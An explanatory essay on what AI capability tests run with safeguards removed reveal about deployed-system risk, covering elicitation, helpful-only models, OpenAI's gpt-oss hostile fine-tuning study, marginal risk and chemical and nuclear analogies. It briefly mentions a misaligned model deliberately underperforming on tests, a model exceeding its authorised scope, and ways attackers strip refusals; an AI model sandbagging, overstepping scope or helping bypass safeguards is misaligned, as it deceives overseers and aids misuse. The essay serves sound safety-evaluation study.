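# What worst-case tests without safeguards show about the risk of deployed AI systems

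## What it means to test a component without its safeguards

Before release, AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test whether their models have dangerous capabilities, such as whether they could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. Government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, run similar tests. Testers often first remove the protections that an ordinary user would meet, and they may also give the model better tools, more time and more expert help than most users have. Companies publish the results in system cards or model reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for such reports, notes that companies cite these results to support claims about how much risk a model poses.

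For example, a tester might remove a language model's trained refusals, switch off the filters on its inputs and outputs, and ask it to plan an intrusion into a simulated company network. If the model succeeds, a newspaper might report that the product built on this model is dangerous.

The product may be dangerous, but the test result alone does not show that. The conclusion also depends on several conditions that the tester did not establish, and perhaps never meant to. Someone who wants to do harm would have to get the same help from the product while its refusals and filters are working, or get hold of the model without them. That person would need roughly the tools and skill that the tester supplied. Real company networks would have to resemble the simulated one, including in whether anyone was monitoring it. And the resulting harm would have to be frequent or severe enough to justify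 calling the product dangerous.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 raised the same question about a real product. Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own grading scheme. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the rating conditional: "with the right tools and access", the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The protections around the product are separate from this rating. A trade-press article, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, concludes that the rating does not mean any user can simply ask Astra to attack hardened systems.

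### Component and system

A component is a part that testers examine by itself, such as a language model, a content classifier or an object detector. A system is the deployed whole in which harm would occur, including the components, safeguards, operators, users and surroundings. A projection is an inference from a test result to the risk of a deployed system.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a system more narrowly, as one or more models combined with other parts, such as a chat interface. It uses a separate term, "deployment environment", for the circumstances of use. The wider sense is more useful for judging risk, which the report defines as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, because the probability that a chat interface will cause harm depends on who uses it, where and for what.

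*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "model" for any general-purpose AI system, including one with a search engine or a content filter attached. "The model is dangerous" could then be a claim about the component alone or about the whole product.

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new language model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic restricts access to it. A capability test on the underlying model examines a component that both systems share. Because the systems have different users and protections, there is no reason to expect them to pose the same risk.

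A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, or limits on access. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. To remove a safeguard for a test, testers need to know where it sits. As Bowen and colleagues explain, a developer may train refusal into the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) or may have a separate classifier trigger an automatic non-answer. Switching off the classifier does not remove the trained refusals.

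### Safeguards off, and everything in favour of harm

An unmitigated test is run with some or all safeguards removed or switched off. A worst-case test is run under conditions that favour harm as much as the tester can manage. A tester who wants to see the most a model could do will usually try for both. The two still vary separately, in good part because of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) or more computation.

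McCaslin and colleagues made up a set of results to show what a good report looks like, and these illustrate how much elicitation can matter. The same final version of their imaginary model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with additional scaffolding (software that helps a model through a task), and 63.7% when it also gets more resources and the best of five answers counts. An effect of this size is plausible. McCaslin and colleagues cite 2023 work by Davidson and others, who found that single techniques of this kind could raise a model's benchmark scores to rival those of significantly larger models.

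A test can be unmitigated and still be far from the worst case. A tester who removes the refusals but asks each question only once, with no tools, learns what the model does with very little help. Alongside the Astra release, OpenAI reported an unmitigated result from a different kind of test, which measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. OpenAI does not mention an attacker in its description of the test. An impossible task puts some pressure on a model, but a hostile user with time and money could add much more.

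A test can also leave every safeguard on and still favour the attacker. In another invented example, McCaslin and colleagues describe a model with three mitigations: refusal training, a filter that blocks certain keywords, and unlearning, which is training meant to erase hazardous knowledge. An internal team then spends six weeks and 240 person-hours trying about ninety techniques against them. How much these conditions favour the attacker depends partly on whether the team adapts its attacks to the defences or keeps them fixed.

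*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among large AI developers, uses the term "maximal capability evaluations" for tests of the most that various actors could get out of a model, or that the model could do by itself in a good set-up. The Forum ties the effort put into such a test to the assumed attacker, so the "worst case" is always relative to that attacker. A sophisticated adversary might have the resources to remove the safety restrictions entirely, while a less sophisticated one would rely on easily available tools and common jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards). Because elicitation techniques improve, often rapidly after a new model appears, the Forum suggests leaving a margin for better techniques or treating results as valid for a limited time.

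### Which version of the model

"With safeguards removed" can mean several things. Bowen and colleagues define a pre-mitigation model as one with no safety mitigations applied, so it refuses no query. On uncontroversial subjects, where refusals do not arise, it should be at least about as capable as the version with safeguards. A post-mitigation model is one to which the developer has applied safety training or input and output filters, and it is normally the version the public uses through a chat service.

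Bowen and colleagues warn that a separate pre-mitigation model may never have existed, although the prefixes suggest that a developer finishes a capable model before adding the safety measures. A developer may instead train a model for several objectives at once, including refusal. The developer then has to make a pre-mitigation model for the test, usually called a "helpful-only" model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the helpful-only snapshots are models from which the company removed safeguards and other harmlessness training.

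"Low-refusal" is a weaker label, because a model with reduced safety restrictions may still refuse some requests. The Frontier Model Forum uses it for models that developers keep only for assessment, with reduced restrictions and sometimes extra training in the capabilities that cause concern. Bowen and colleagues complained in 2025 that Anthropic had not stated how often the versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that it called "low-refusal" refused. They also found that Meta's models "without guardrails" still refused requests in one set of cyber tests.

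A low score from such a model is ambiguous, because the model may have been unable to do the task or may have declined it. Developers can check for signs that it declined. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of one such check. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness.

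Willingness and ability can also go into a formula. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a study of models whose weights anyone can download, estimates

effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy

where compliance measures how readily the model answers dangerous requests and accuracy how often it gets dangerous subject matter right. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.8 and a compliance of 0.05. The product is 0.04. Remove the safeguards so that compliance rises to 0.95, leave the knowledge alone, and it becomes 0.76. Those inputs are only for illustration, but the measured pattern is of this kind. On biology questions most of the original models stayed below 0.05, and with the safeguards gone the value rose with the size of the model. Accuracy held steady. The safeguards had been holding down compliance and had left the knowledge intact.

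Removing safeguards can nonetheless damage a model. When the same researchers removed them by fine-tuning, the models' answers to harmless questions typically rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', with a smaller loss in larger models. A more targeted method left quality almost unchanged. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored better with its mitigations than without them on two chemical and biological tests. They think this suggests that training a model to be helpful-only may degrade its performance, and they see it as a reason to test both versions. A helpful-only model can therefore have faults that the deployed model lacks, so testers can't assume that the two differ only in their safeguards.

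Bowen and colleagues want both results published because the two together support conclusions that neither supports alone. They interpret the four combinations of results as follows.

| | Consistently refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found before mitigation | Probably safe to deploy, even with public weights | Perhaps safe now, but needs stronger mitigations before a more capable model arrives |
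| Dangerous ability found before mitigation | Perhaps safe behind a restricted service, with the weights well guarded | Needs stronger safeguards before any deployment |

A test of the scheme covered four models from 2024. Ability was measured with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the deployed models almost never refused them. Compliance was measured with 39 open-ended questions that a safety classifier had marked unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe questions and o1 with 10 to 15%, while both scored 70 to 75% on the multiple-choice questions. If 60% accuracy is already too much, GPT-4o belongs in the bottom right-hand cell and o1 in the bottom left. If anything up to 80% is acceptable, both move to the top row, although the measurements are the same. The test results can't determine the cutoff, which is a judgement about how much chemistry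 knowledge makes a model dangerous in the world.

### From the test to the deployment

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between results before deployment and behaviour afterwards. For tests with safeguards removed, it helps to split this gap into four parts.

- Safeguards: the deployed product has refusals, filters, monitoring or access limits that the tester took away.
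- Attacker: the people who would misuse the product may have less skill, time and money than the testers, or more.
- Surroundings: a test usually scores an isolated task and leaves out what else stands between the task and the harm, such as restricted materials, specialised facilities or people defending a network.
- Scale: a tester counts successes over a limited number of attempts, whereas at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

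A system can behave worse in deployment than in testing. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that developers had fine-tuned to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models.

Projections across these gaps can be rule-out or rule-in inferences. Suppose a parent wants to know whether a toddler can get at the medicine in a locked cabinet high on the wall. The parent unlocks the cabinet, puts a stool under it and watches. If the toddler still cannot reach the bottle, the parent may conclude that the medicine is safe when the cabinet is locked and the stool is put away. This is a rule-out inference, which treats the risk as low because harm did not occur even under conditions that favoured it. If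 the toddler takes the bottle, the parent may conclude that the medicine is a danger where it normally stands. This is a rule-in inference, which treats the risk as high because harm occurred under conditions that favoured it.

McCaslin and colleagues use the same words for a shorter inference, from a test score to whether a model has a given capability. In their example, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence against expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting, because science undergraduates reach 60% and the test is probably easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only minor evidence for the skill, and further testing is needed. Establishing whether a model has the skill would not close any of the four gaps.

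The newspaper in the plain case drew a rule-in inference about a product. A result that Anthropic published in July 2026 could support a rule-out inference instead. In a test of harmful influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 remained well below the capability needed to run such a campaign autonomously, and the fully trained model refused.

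## The argument that an unmitigated test sets an upper limit on risk

A rule-out inference, such as the one from Anthropic's influence-campaign test, uses the test result as an upper limit on the risk. OpenAI relied partly on this kind of argument when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and engineers in older fields such as nuclear safety reason similarly.

Written out, the argument has four premises.

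1. Attackers can bypass the safeguards, steal the model from behind them or train them away, so the test should do without them.
2. The testers brought out all the ability that an attacker could.
3. The test tasks cover what the harm requires.
4. Deployment adds no ability that the test lacked.

The conclusion is that a model which failed to cause harm in the test poses no serious risk in use.

Let M stand for the most dangerous performance that the testers obtained, D for the most dangerous performance that an attacker could obtain from the deployed system, and c for the level that counts as serious. The premises have to secure

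D ≤ M

If the risk measured without safeguards (M) is below the threshold (c), then the deployed system's risk (D) is too, and the risk is low. If M is above c, D may still be anywhere between zero and M. A negative result can therefore support the conclusion that the deployed system's risk is low, but a positive result doesn't show that the product is dangerous unless someone also shows that D is close to M.

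Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, raise a basic objection. A model's success at a task shows that it can do at least that much, but a failure shows much less, because better prompting, tools or training might have brought success. The test result is therefore a lower limit on the model's ability, while the argument treats it as an upper limit. It can be both, because the upper limit applies only to what attackers can get the model to do, and it holds as long as the testers are better at drawing out the model's abilities than the attackers are.

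### Getting past the safeguards

A rule-out inference doesn't need the premise about safeguards, because if the safeguards hold, D falls further below M and the negative result stands. Unlike the other three premises, this one explains why the test is run without safeguards. The inference does assume that removing the safeguards leaves the model's abilities intact. The o1 scores suggest that this assumption is sometimes false. Testing both versions and using the higher score solves this problem.

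For a model that a company keeps on its own servers, Bowen and colleagues list several ways to get around the safeguards. Jailbreaks keep succeeding on new models. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, and researchers have easily bypassed the moderation on these services. Thieves or insiders could also take the weights. Most users will do none of this, so an unmitigated test overstates what they could achieve. A defender of the test can accept this because overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it.

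The premise is close to plain fact for open weights, which anyone can download. Whoever runs the model can leave out the filters, and trained refusals are not much harder to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that inventors of tamper-resistant training often claim it withstands hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. The most that other teams have confirmed in their own attacks is several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

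A positive result is stronger evidence of risk for a model with open weights than for one with closed weights, because the tested model and the one an attacker would have have nearly the same safeguards. The test still differs from real use in the attacker, the surroundings and the scale.

### What the testers could bring out

The premise about elicitation has failed badly at least once. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With new scaffolding from another project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Taking 5% as the upper limit would have understated the model's first-attempt success rate by a factor of fourteen.

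Defenders of the argument reply that testers only need to outdo attackers, not find the true maximum. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse by people. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not outdo a state, and they can't easily check because states keep their capabilities secret.

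The reply is also weakest for open weights, where safeguards matter least. Once a developer publishes the weights or has them stolen, attackers can work with the model as the testers did, for as long as they like, so the testers' lead over them is smallest here.

The reply doesn't work at all for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, because there is no human attacker to outdo. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned model might use abilities that nobody had found, or deliberately do badly on a test.

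### Whether the tasks cover the harm

A harm usually takes several steps. If every step has to succeed, the chance of the whole can't exceed the chance of the least likely step:

P(harm) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Suppose a plot has four necessary steps, and a novice with the model's help would manage them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.02. The plot would succeed at most 2% of the time, however good the model is at the other three steps. A failed test on one necessary step can therefore be enough for a rule-out inference, whereas passing tests on three of the four steps shows very little about whether the plot would succeed. The failure is stronger evidence if the test was easier than the real step.

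A weakness of this argument is that the capabilities "necessary" for a harm depend on who is attempting it. A trained microbiologist doesn't need help with the step that defeats a novice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "bottleneck capabilities" for those whose presence or absence most directly determines whether a harm can happen. The testers may also have missed a route to the harm altogether. Barnett and Thiergart think that current evaluations are extremely likely either to miss such a route or to bring out too little of the model's ability.

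A defender of the argument can repair its premise by limiting the claim to specific routes and kinds of attacker. This weakens the conclusion from "this model poses no serious risk" to "this model gives a novice no serious help along the routes that we tested".

### What deployment adds

People who use a model outside the test can give it documents, tools and software that the testers didn't have. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and others, who filtered dangerous biological material out of a model's training data. The filtering held up well against later fine-tuning, but the model could still answer questions on biological threats effectively when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Testers who gave the model no such documents would miss this ability.

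Tse and colleagues propose that developers repeat the affected tests whenever the model's training, tools, agent abilities or release method change materially. Retesting is a good solution while the developer controls the model. After an open release, however, a new test may reveal a danger when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss. Recent open-weight releases had included figures on how often the published model refused unsafe requests. Those figures do not account for attackers who alter the model, so OpenAI altered a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two gpt-oss models, as an attacker might.

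The assumed attacker has technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by reward), the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. This attacker could not build a model of the same quality from scratch. OpenAI used its most effective training methods, which few real attackers would have had in 2025.

A first stage of further training cut refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks. OpenAI then tried to improve the model's ability in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it trained the model on specialist material with a web browser available. For cybersecurity, it used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break a program or a cipher to find a hidden string.

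In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared the result with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In cybersecurity they used only o3, which almost never refused the tasks. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for instance, give a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological threat.

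| Test | gpt-oss after the extra training, against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of a biological attack | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Lower | Significantly higher |
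| Four outside biology tests by SecureBio, averaged | Similar | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Lower | No comparison |
| Five cyber ranges, without hints | Both 0% | No comparison |

The released model scored about 0% on the long-answer questions because it refused to answer them. The refusals had to be removed because a reader might have taken that score for ignorance. After the training, the model passed the experts' approximate score of 20%. It still scored below a strong expert's 54% on finding errors in protocols, even though it was trained on data made specifically for that skill.

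The cyber results were lower, and the extra training barely changed them. On the professional challenges, the gain was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused a cyber task, so removing refusals gained nothing, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general problems: the model misjudged its time, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI also tried training on another model's successful solutions and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next moves, but none of these additions improved the results by more than four percentage points.

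An attacker can also just keep trying. Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the professional challenges:

share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat the same failures. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. In an invented example with p = 0.2, seven independent attempts would solve over 75% of the challenges. With the same p and an α of 0.31, it would take about 360 attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts. They add that this many may be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws in private, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

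Wallace and colleagues write that poor performance on their cyber tests strongly indicates that a model lacks skills needed for autonomous attacks, but that good performance would not guarantee it had reached "High". The 0% score on the ranges is good evidence that such skills are lacking, since four of the five ranges were easy and all were simpler than a real company's network.

The study fully met the argument's premise about safeguards, but may not have fully met those about elicitation and coverage. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their elicitation may have fallen short. They used fairly little training data and simple scaffolding, and other researchers had got better results with more elaborate software. They also didn't try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data, as an attacker might. There may be little to gain from doing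 so, since they found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data had no such reduction. On coverage, most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for important steps, and the cyber training included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

The comparison with open rivals has a further flaw. OpenAI didn't give the other models the same hostile training or tools, so, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, the study understated their worst case. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. If a rival without this training matches the specially trained gpt-oss, the rival is at least as capable on that test, but if gpt-oss comes out ahead, the training may explain its lead. The bias somewhat strengthens the study's conclusion that the release added little to what was already available. It also means that nobody had measured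 how dangerous the available models were.

OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release. I would give the most weight to the cyber ranges and the comparison with a helpful-only o3, and much less to the ranking among open models.

### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

As of 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests with hostile fine-tuning before release. Gpt-oss had over 3 million downloads a month from the Hugging Face website.

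Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, has endorsed worst-case testing in principle. It worked with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, to write the framework by Tse and colleagues. They say that developers should treat worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release. In their view, full release is acceptable only if the risk from modified versions is also broadly acceptable, and in intermediate cases the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and through an online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

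The models have also improved. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If that lag held for cyber ability, open models would match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates "Critical", between March and September 2027. A negative result for gpt-oss in 2025 is not evidence about models that capable.

### Comparison with an accepted model

Besides the upper-limit argument, the gpt-oss study argues that o3 was below "High" and that gpt-oss was mostly no better than o3. Such a comparison takes little effort and doesn't require deciding exactly which score is dangerous, but any mistake in judging the older model carries over to the assessment of the newer one.

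A second difficulty arises when the older model is closed. OpenAI could monitor o3 and withdraw it but can do neither with gpt-oss, so the two models may leave different residual risks even if they have the same ability. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of ability than a proprietary one. The comparison can therefore show that gpt-oss is no more able than o3, but OpenAI would need a further argument to show that releasing it is as acceptable.

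### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk under some baseline. The argument for using it is that a restriction does little good if the same help is freely available elsewhere. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call this approach generally sensible and note that marginal risk is easier to measure than the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe.

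How much risk a release adds depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues mention human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* mainly contrasts a world without modern AI with one that already contains the most dangerous models available. Suppose a company accepts any release that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, and ten successive releases each add that much. The tenth passes because it adds only 0.2 points compared with the models already available, even though the ten together have added 2 points compared with a world without AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the edition before the one by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It also notes that better defences in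 society could keep marginal risk low while models improve.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the practice of judging each open-weight release against the previous one. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning about their own method and want developers to consider absolute risk too.

Marginal risk can also make a very dangerous developer look harmless. A reply to the forum post *marginal risk is bs* considers three developers, each with an independent probability of 80%. If that is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without the third developer it is 96%, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points despite its own 80% chance.

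Even so, Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit comparisons with competitors in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks that organisations had published by October 2025. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's framework had a similar clause, with a promise to press for regulation in the United States. Microsoft's framework measured a model's uplift against other available tools, including open-weight models.

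To use such a clause properly, a company has to know what its competitor's model can do and how good its safeguards are. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can find this out, because they already struggle to assess their own models and safeguards. If the baseline is an open-weight model that nobody has tested under hostile fine-tuning, the company doesn't know the baseline risk, so it can't calculate how much risk its own model adds. Some risks also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe product adds harm even if it is no more capable than the first.

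### Safety margins

Since elicitation improves after a test, a developer can demand that the score fall short of the danger level by some margin m. The rule-out condition becomes

M + m < c

The margin m is hard to choose. In the gpt-oss cyber tests, the additional methods added no more than 4 points, while new scaffolding added 66 points for GPT-4 Turbo. A margin large enough to cover a 66-point gain would rule out almost nothing, but one based on the gpt-oss result would have been too small for GPT-4 Turbo. For an open-weight model, the margin also has to remain large enough for as long as copies are in use.

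Companies use a second kind of margin to cover models they have not yet trained. They test for weaker "precursor" abilities and assume these will appear well before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart find little support for that assumption, since the precursor and dangerous abilities might appear together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the buffer between test results and thresholds differs across company frameworks.

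### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues distinguish four combinations of ability and refusal, which determine what argument can be made for a model's safety. The upper-limit argument applies to any model that shows no dangerous ability, whether or not it refuses. A model that has dangerous ability but consistently refuses needs a safety argument based on its safeguards, and Bowen and colleagues would withhold fine-tuning access until those safeguards are highly reliable. Neither argument is available for a model that has dangerous ability and often complies with harmful requests.

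*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) includes a trial of its own scheme that shows how easily the upper-limit argument can go wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 55% on the chemistry questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%, and both complied with 10 to 15% of the unsafe requests. Because these results fall below its cut-offs of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, the paper suggests that both models might be safe even with open weights. But it tested the public versions without special elicitation and describes the scores as lower limits, and Claude's accuracy was about five points below the cut-off. The paper also stresses that both cut-offs are arbitrary.

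Bowen and colleagues argue for reporting both results, even though one good argument, such as that the model can't do the harm, might seem enough. They say the refusal results show whether the safeguards will be ready when a later model can do the harm, and the ability results show how bad things would be if the safeguards failed. They accept the objection that a helpful-only model is itself dangerous to make and store, and recommend strict limits on access. They also want government bodies to be able to test the version without safeguards, and ask companies to say at least which capability thresholds a model has crossed.

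The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its second draft would have required them to compare a model's risk with and without mitigations, and Bowen and colleagues warned that later drafts might drop this requirement. The final Code, published in July 2025, requires developers to send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the report must detail how the developer identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks. Reporting these details does not by itself require a developer to compare results with and without mitigations.

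The final Code is stricter about elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, that minimise under-elicitation and match the abilities of likely misusers. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows less advanced methods if they are enough to conclusively rule out a systemic risk. A developer may also skip independent outside evaluation if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

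The strictest version of the test uses a model specially trained for a dangerous task. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, found that only OpenAI had committed to testing such models, and that it was unclear from public reports whether OpenAI was keeping the commitment. A developer that reports a low score without this training has tested only what its ordinary model does without refusals. An attacker with the weights and a training budget could train that model further for the dangerous task.

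## Unmitigated worst cases in chemical safety, nuclear safety and software security

Anyone who tests a hazard without its safeguards has to decide which safeguards to leave out and how the result may be used. Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors settled both questions for their own fields decades ago, and software security has its own conventions.

### Chemical releases

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a Risk Management Program for sites that hold more than a set quantity of a listed dangerous substance. Its rules appear in *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), published in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The rules divide safeguards into passive mitigation, which needs no human, mechanical or other energy input, and active mitigation, which does. A dike around a tank is passive, and a scrubber that cleans escaped chlorine out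 of the air is active.

Every owner must work out a worst-case release, in which the largest amount held in a single vessel or pipe all gets out. The owner assumes that a toxic gas escapes over ten minutes, so a container with 1,000 kg of chlorine releases 100 kg a minute. A toxic liquid is assumed to spill at once and spread into a pool one centimetre deep. The owner then calculates how far away the substance would still be dangerous. The owner doesn't have to explain how the container failed, as EPA's *Must I anticipate a specific cause for the worst-case scenario* confirms for toxic substances.

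Most owners must also analyse an alternative scenario, which has to be more likely than the worst case.

| | Worst-case scenario | Alternative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Everything in the vessel or pipe escapes | A likelier accident, such as a split hose, a failed weld or an overfilled tank |
| Weather | Wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, unless local records justify milder assumptions | Typical for the site |
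| Safeguards that count | Passive only | Passive and active |
| Reach | Wherever the calculation leads | Beyond the site, unless no likelier accident would get that far |

A safeguard counts in either scenario only if it would still work after the event that caused the release, so a dike that the bursting tank would knock down doesn't count.

EPA's worst case is a convention about which protections to trust, and a worse accident is possible. It covers one vessel, although a real disaster might empty several. The owner may also rely on written procedures that limit how full the tank gets, which work only if people follow them.

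EPA uses the result mainly to sort processes into three levels of regulation. A process qualifies for the lightest, Program 1, only if the worst case would not reach any place where members of the public might be, such as a home, school or park. The process must also have gone five years without an accident that caused death, injury or environmental response work offsite, and the owner must have coordinated emergency procedures with local responders. The owner can then certify that "no additional measures are necessary to prevent offsite impacts". This is a rule-out inference, but it depends on the accident record and emergency coordination as well as the worst-case calculation.

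If the worst case does reach the public, the process moves to Program 2 or 3, where the owner has to manage the risk through prevention work and emergency planning, and analyse the alternative scenario as well. EPA does not conclude that the plant is too dangerous to run, and the added scrutiny is a much weaker consequence than a rule-in inference would justify.

In EPA's *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios*, the operator of a wastewater plant asks how to treat a scrubber meant to keep any chlorine release from endangering people offsite. The worst-case scenario can't count the scrubber, so the result is the same with or without one. The alternative scenario, which covers a more likely release, may count it and so can show its effect. Even if no such release would leave the site with the scrubber working, the owner must still analyse one and document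 it.

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed in February to change the agency's 2024 amendments to the programme. The proposal was not yet final in August, according to a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The two scenarios date from the 1990s.

### Nuclear accidents

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and a reactor loses the water that cools its fuel. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel even after the chain reaction stops, so an emergency system has to supply more water. The eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* requires the plant's operator to show by calculation that the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, would get no hotter than 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).

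One permitted method uses a set of deliberately pessimistic assumptions known as Appendix K. In eCFR's *ECCS Evaluation Models*, these include the following:

- The reactor has been running at 1.02 times its licensed power, unless the operator can justify a smaller allowance for instrument error.
- Decay heat from fission products is 1.2 times the value in a 1971 standard.
- The breaks under study include a complete break of the largest pipe in the primary cooling system.
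- The most damaging single failure in the emergency cooling equipment has already happened.

Unlike EPA's worst case, this calculation assumes that most active safeguards work, including any emergency pumps that the single failure has not disabled. An accident analysis can be highly pessimistic without assuming that every safeguard is gone.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has allowed a second method since 1988. The operator models the accident as realistically as possible, compares the model with experiments and estimates the uncertainty. There must then be a high probability that the real accident would stay within the limits. In its guide to the method, NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the agency accepts 95%. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the operator can meet this with

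T + 2σ ≤ 2,200 °F

where T is the best estimate of the peak temperature and σ its standard deviation. Two standard deviations go slightly beyond the 95% level, as an allowance for error in the assumed distribution.

Suppose T is 1,600 °F and σ is 150 °F. The left-hand side is then 1,900 °F, which is 300 °F below the limit. An Appendix K calculation for the same reactor might give 2,150 °F. Someone who saw only that figure would think the margin was 50 °F, and could not tell how much pessimistic assumptions had raised it.

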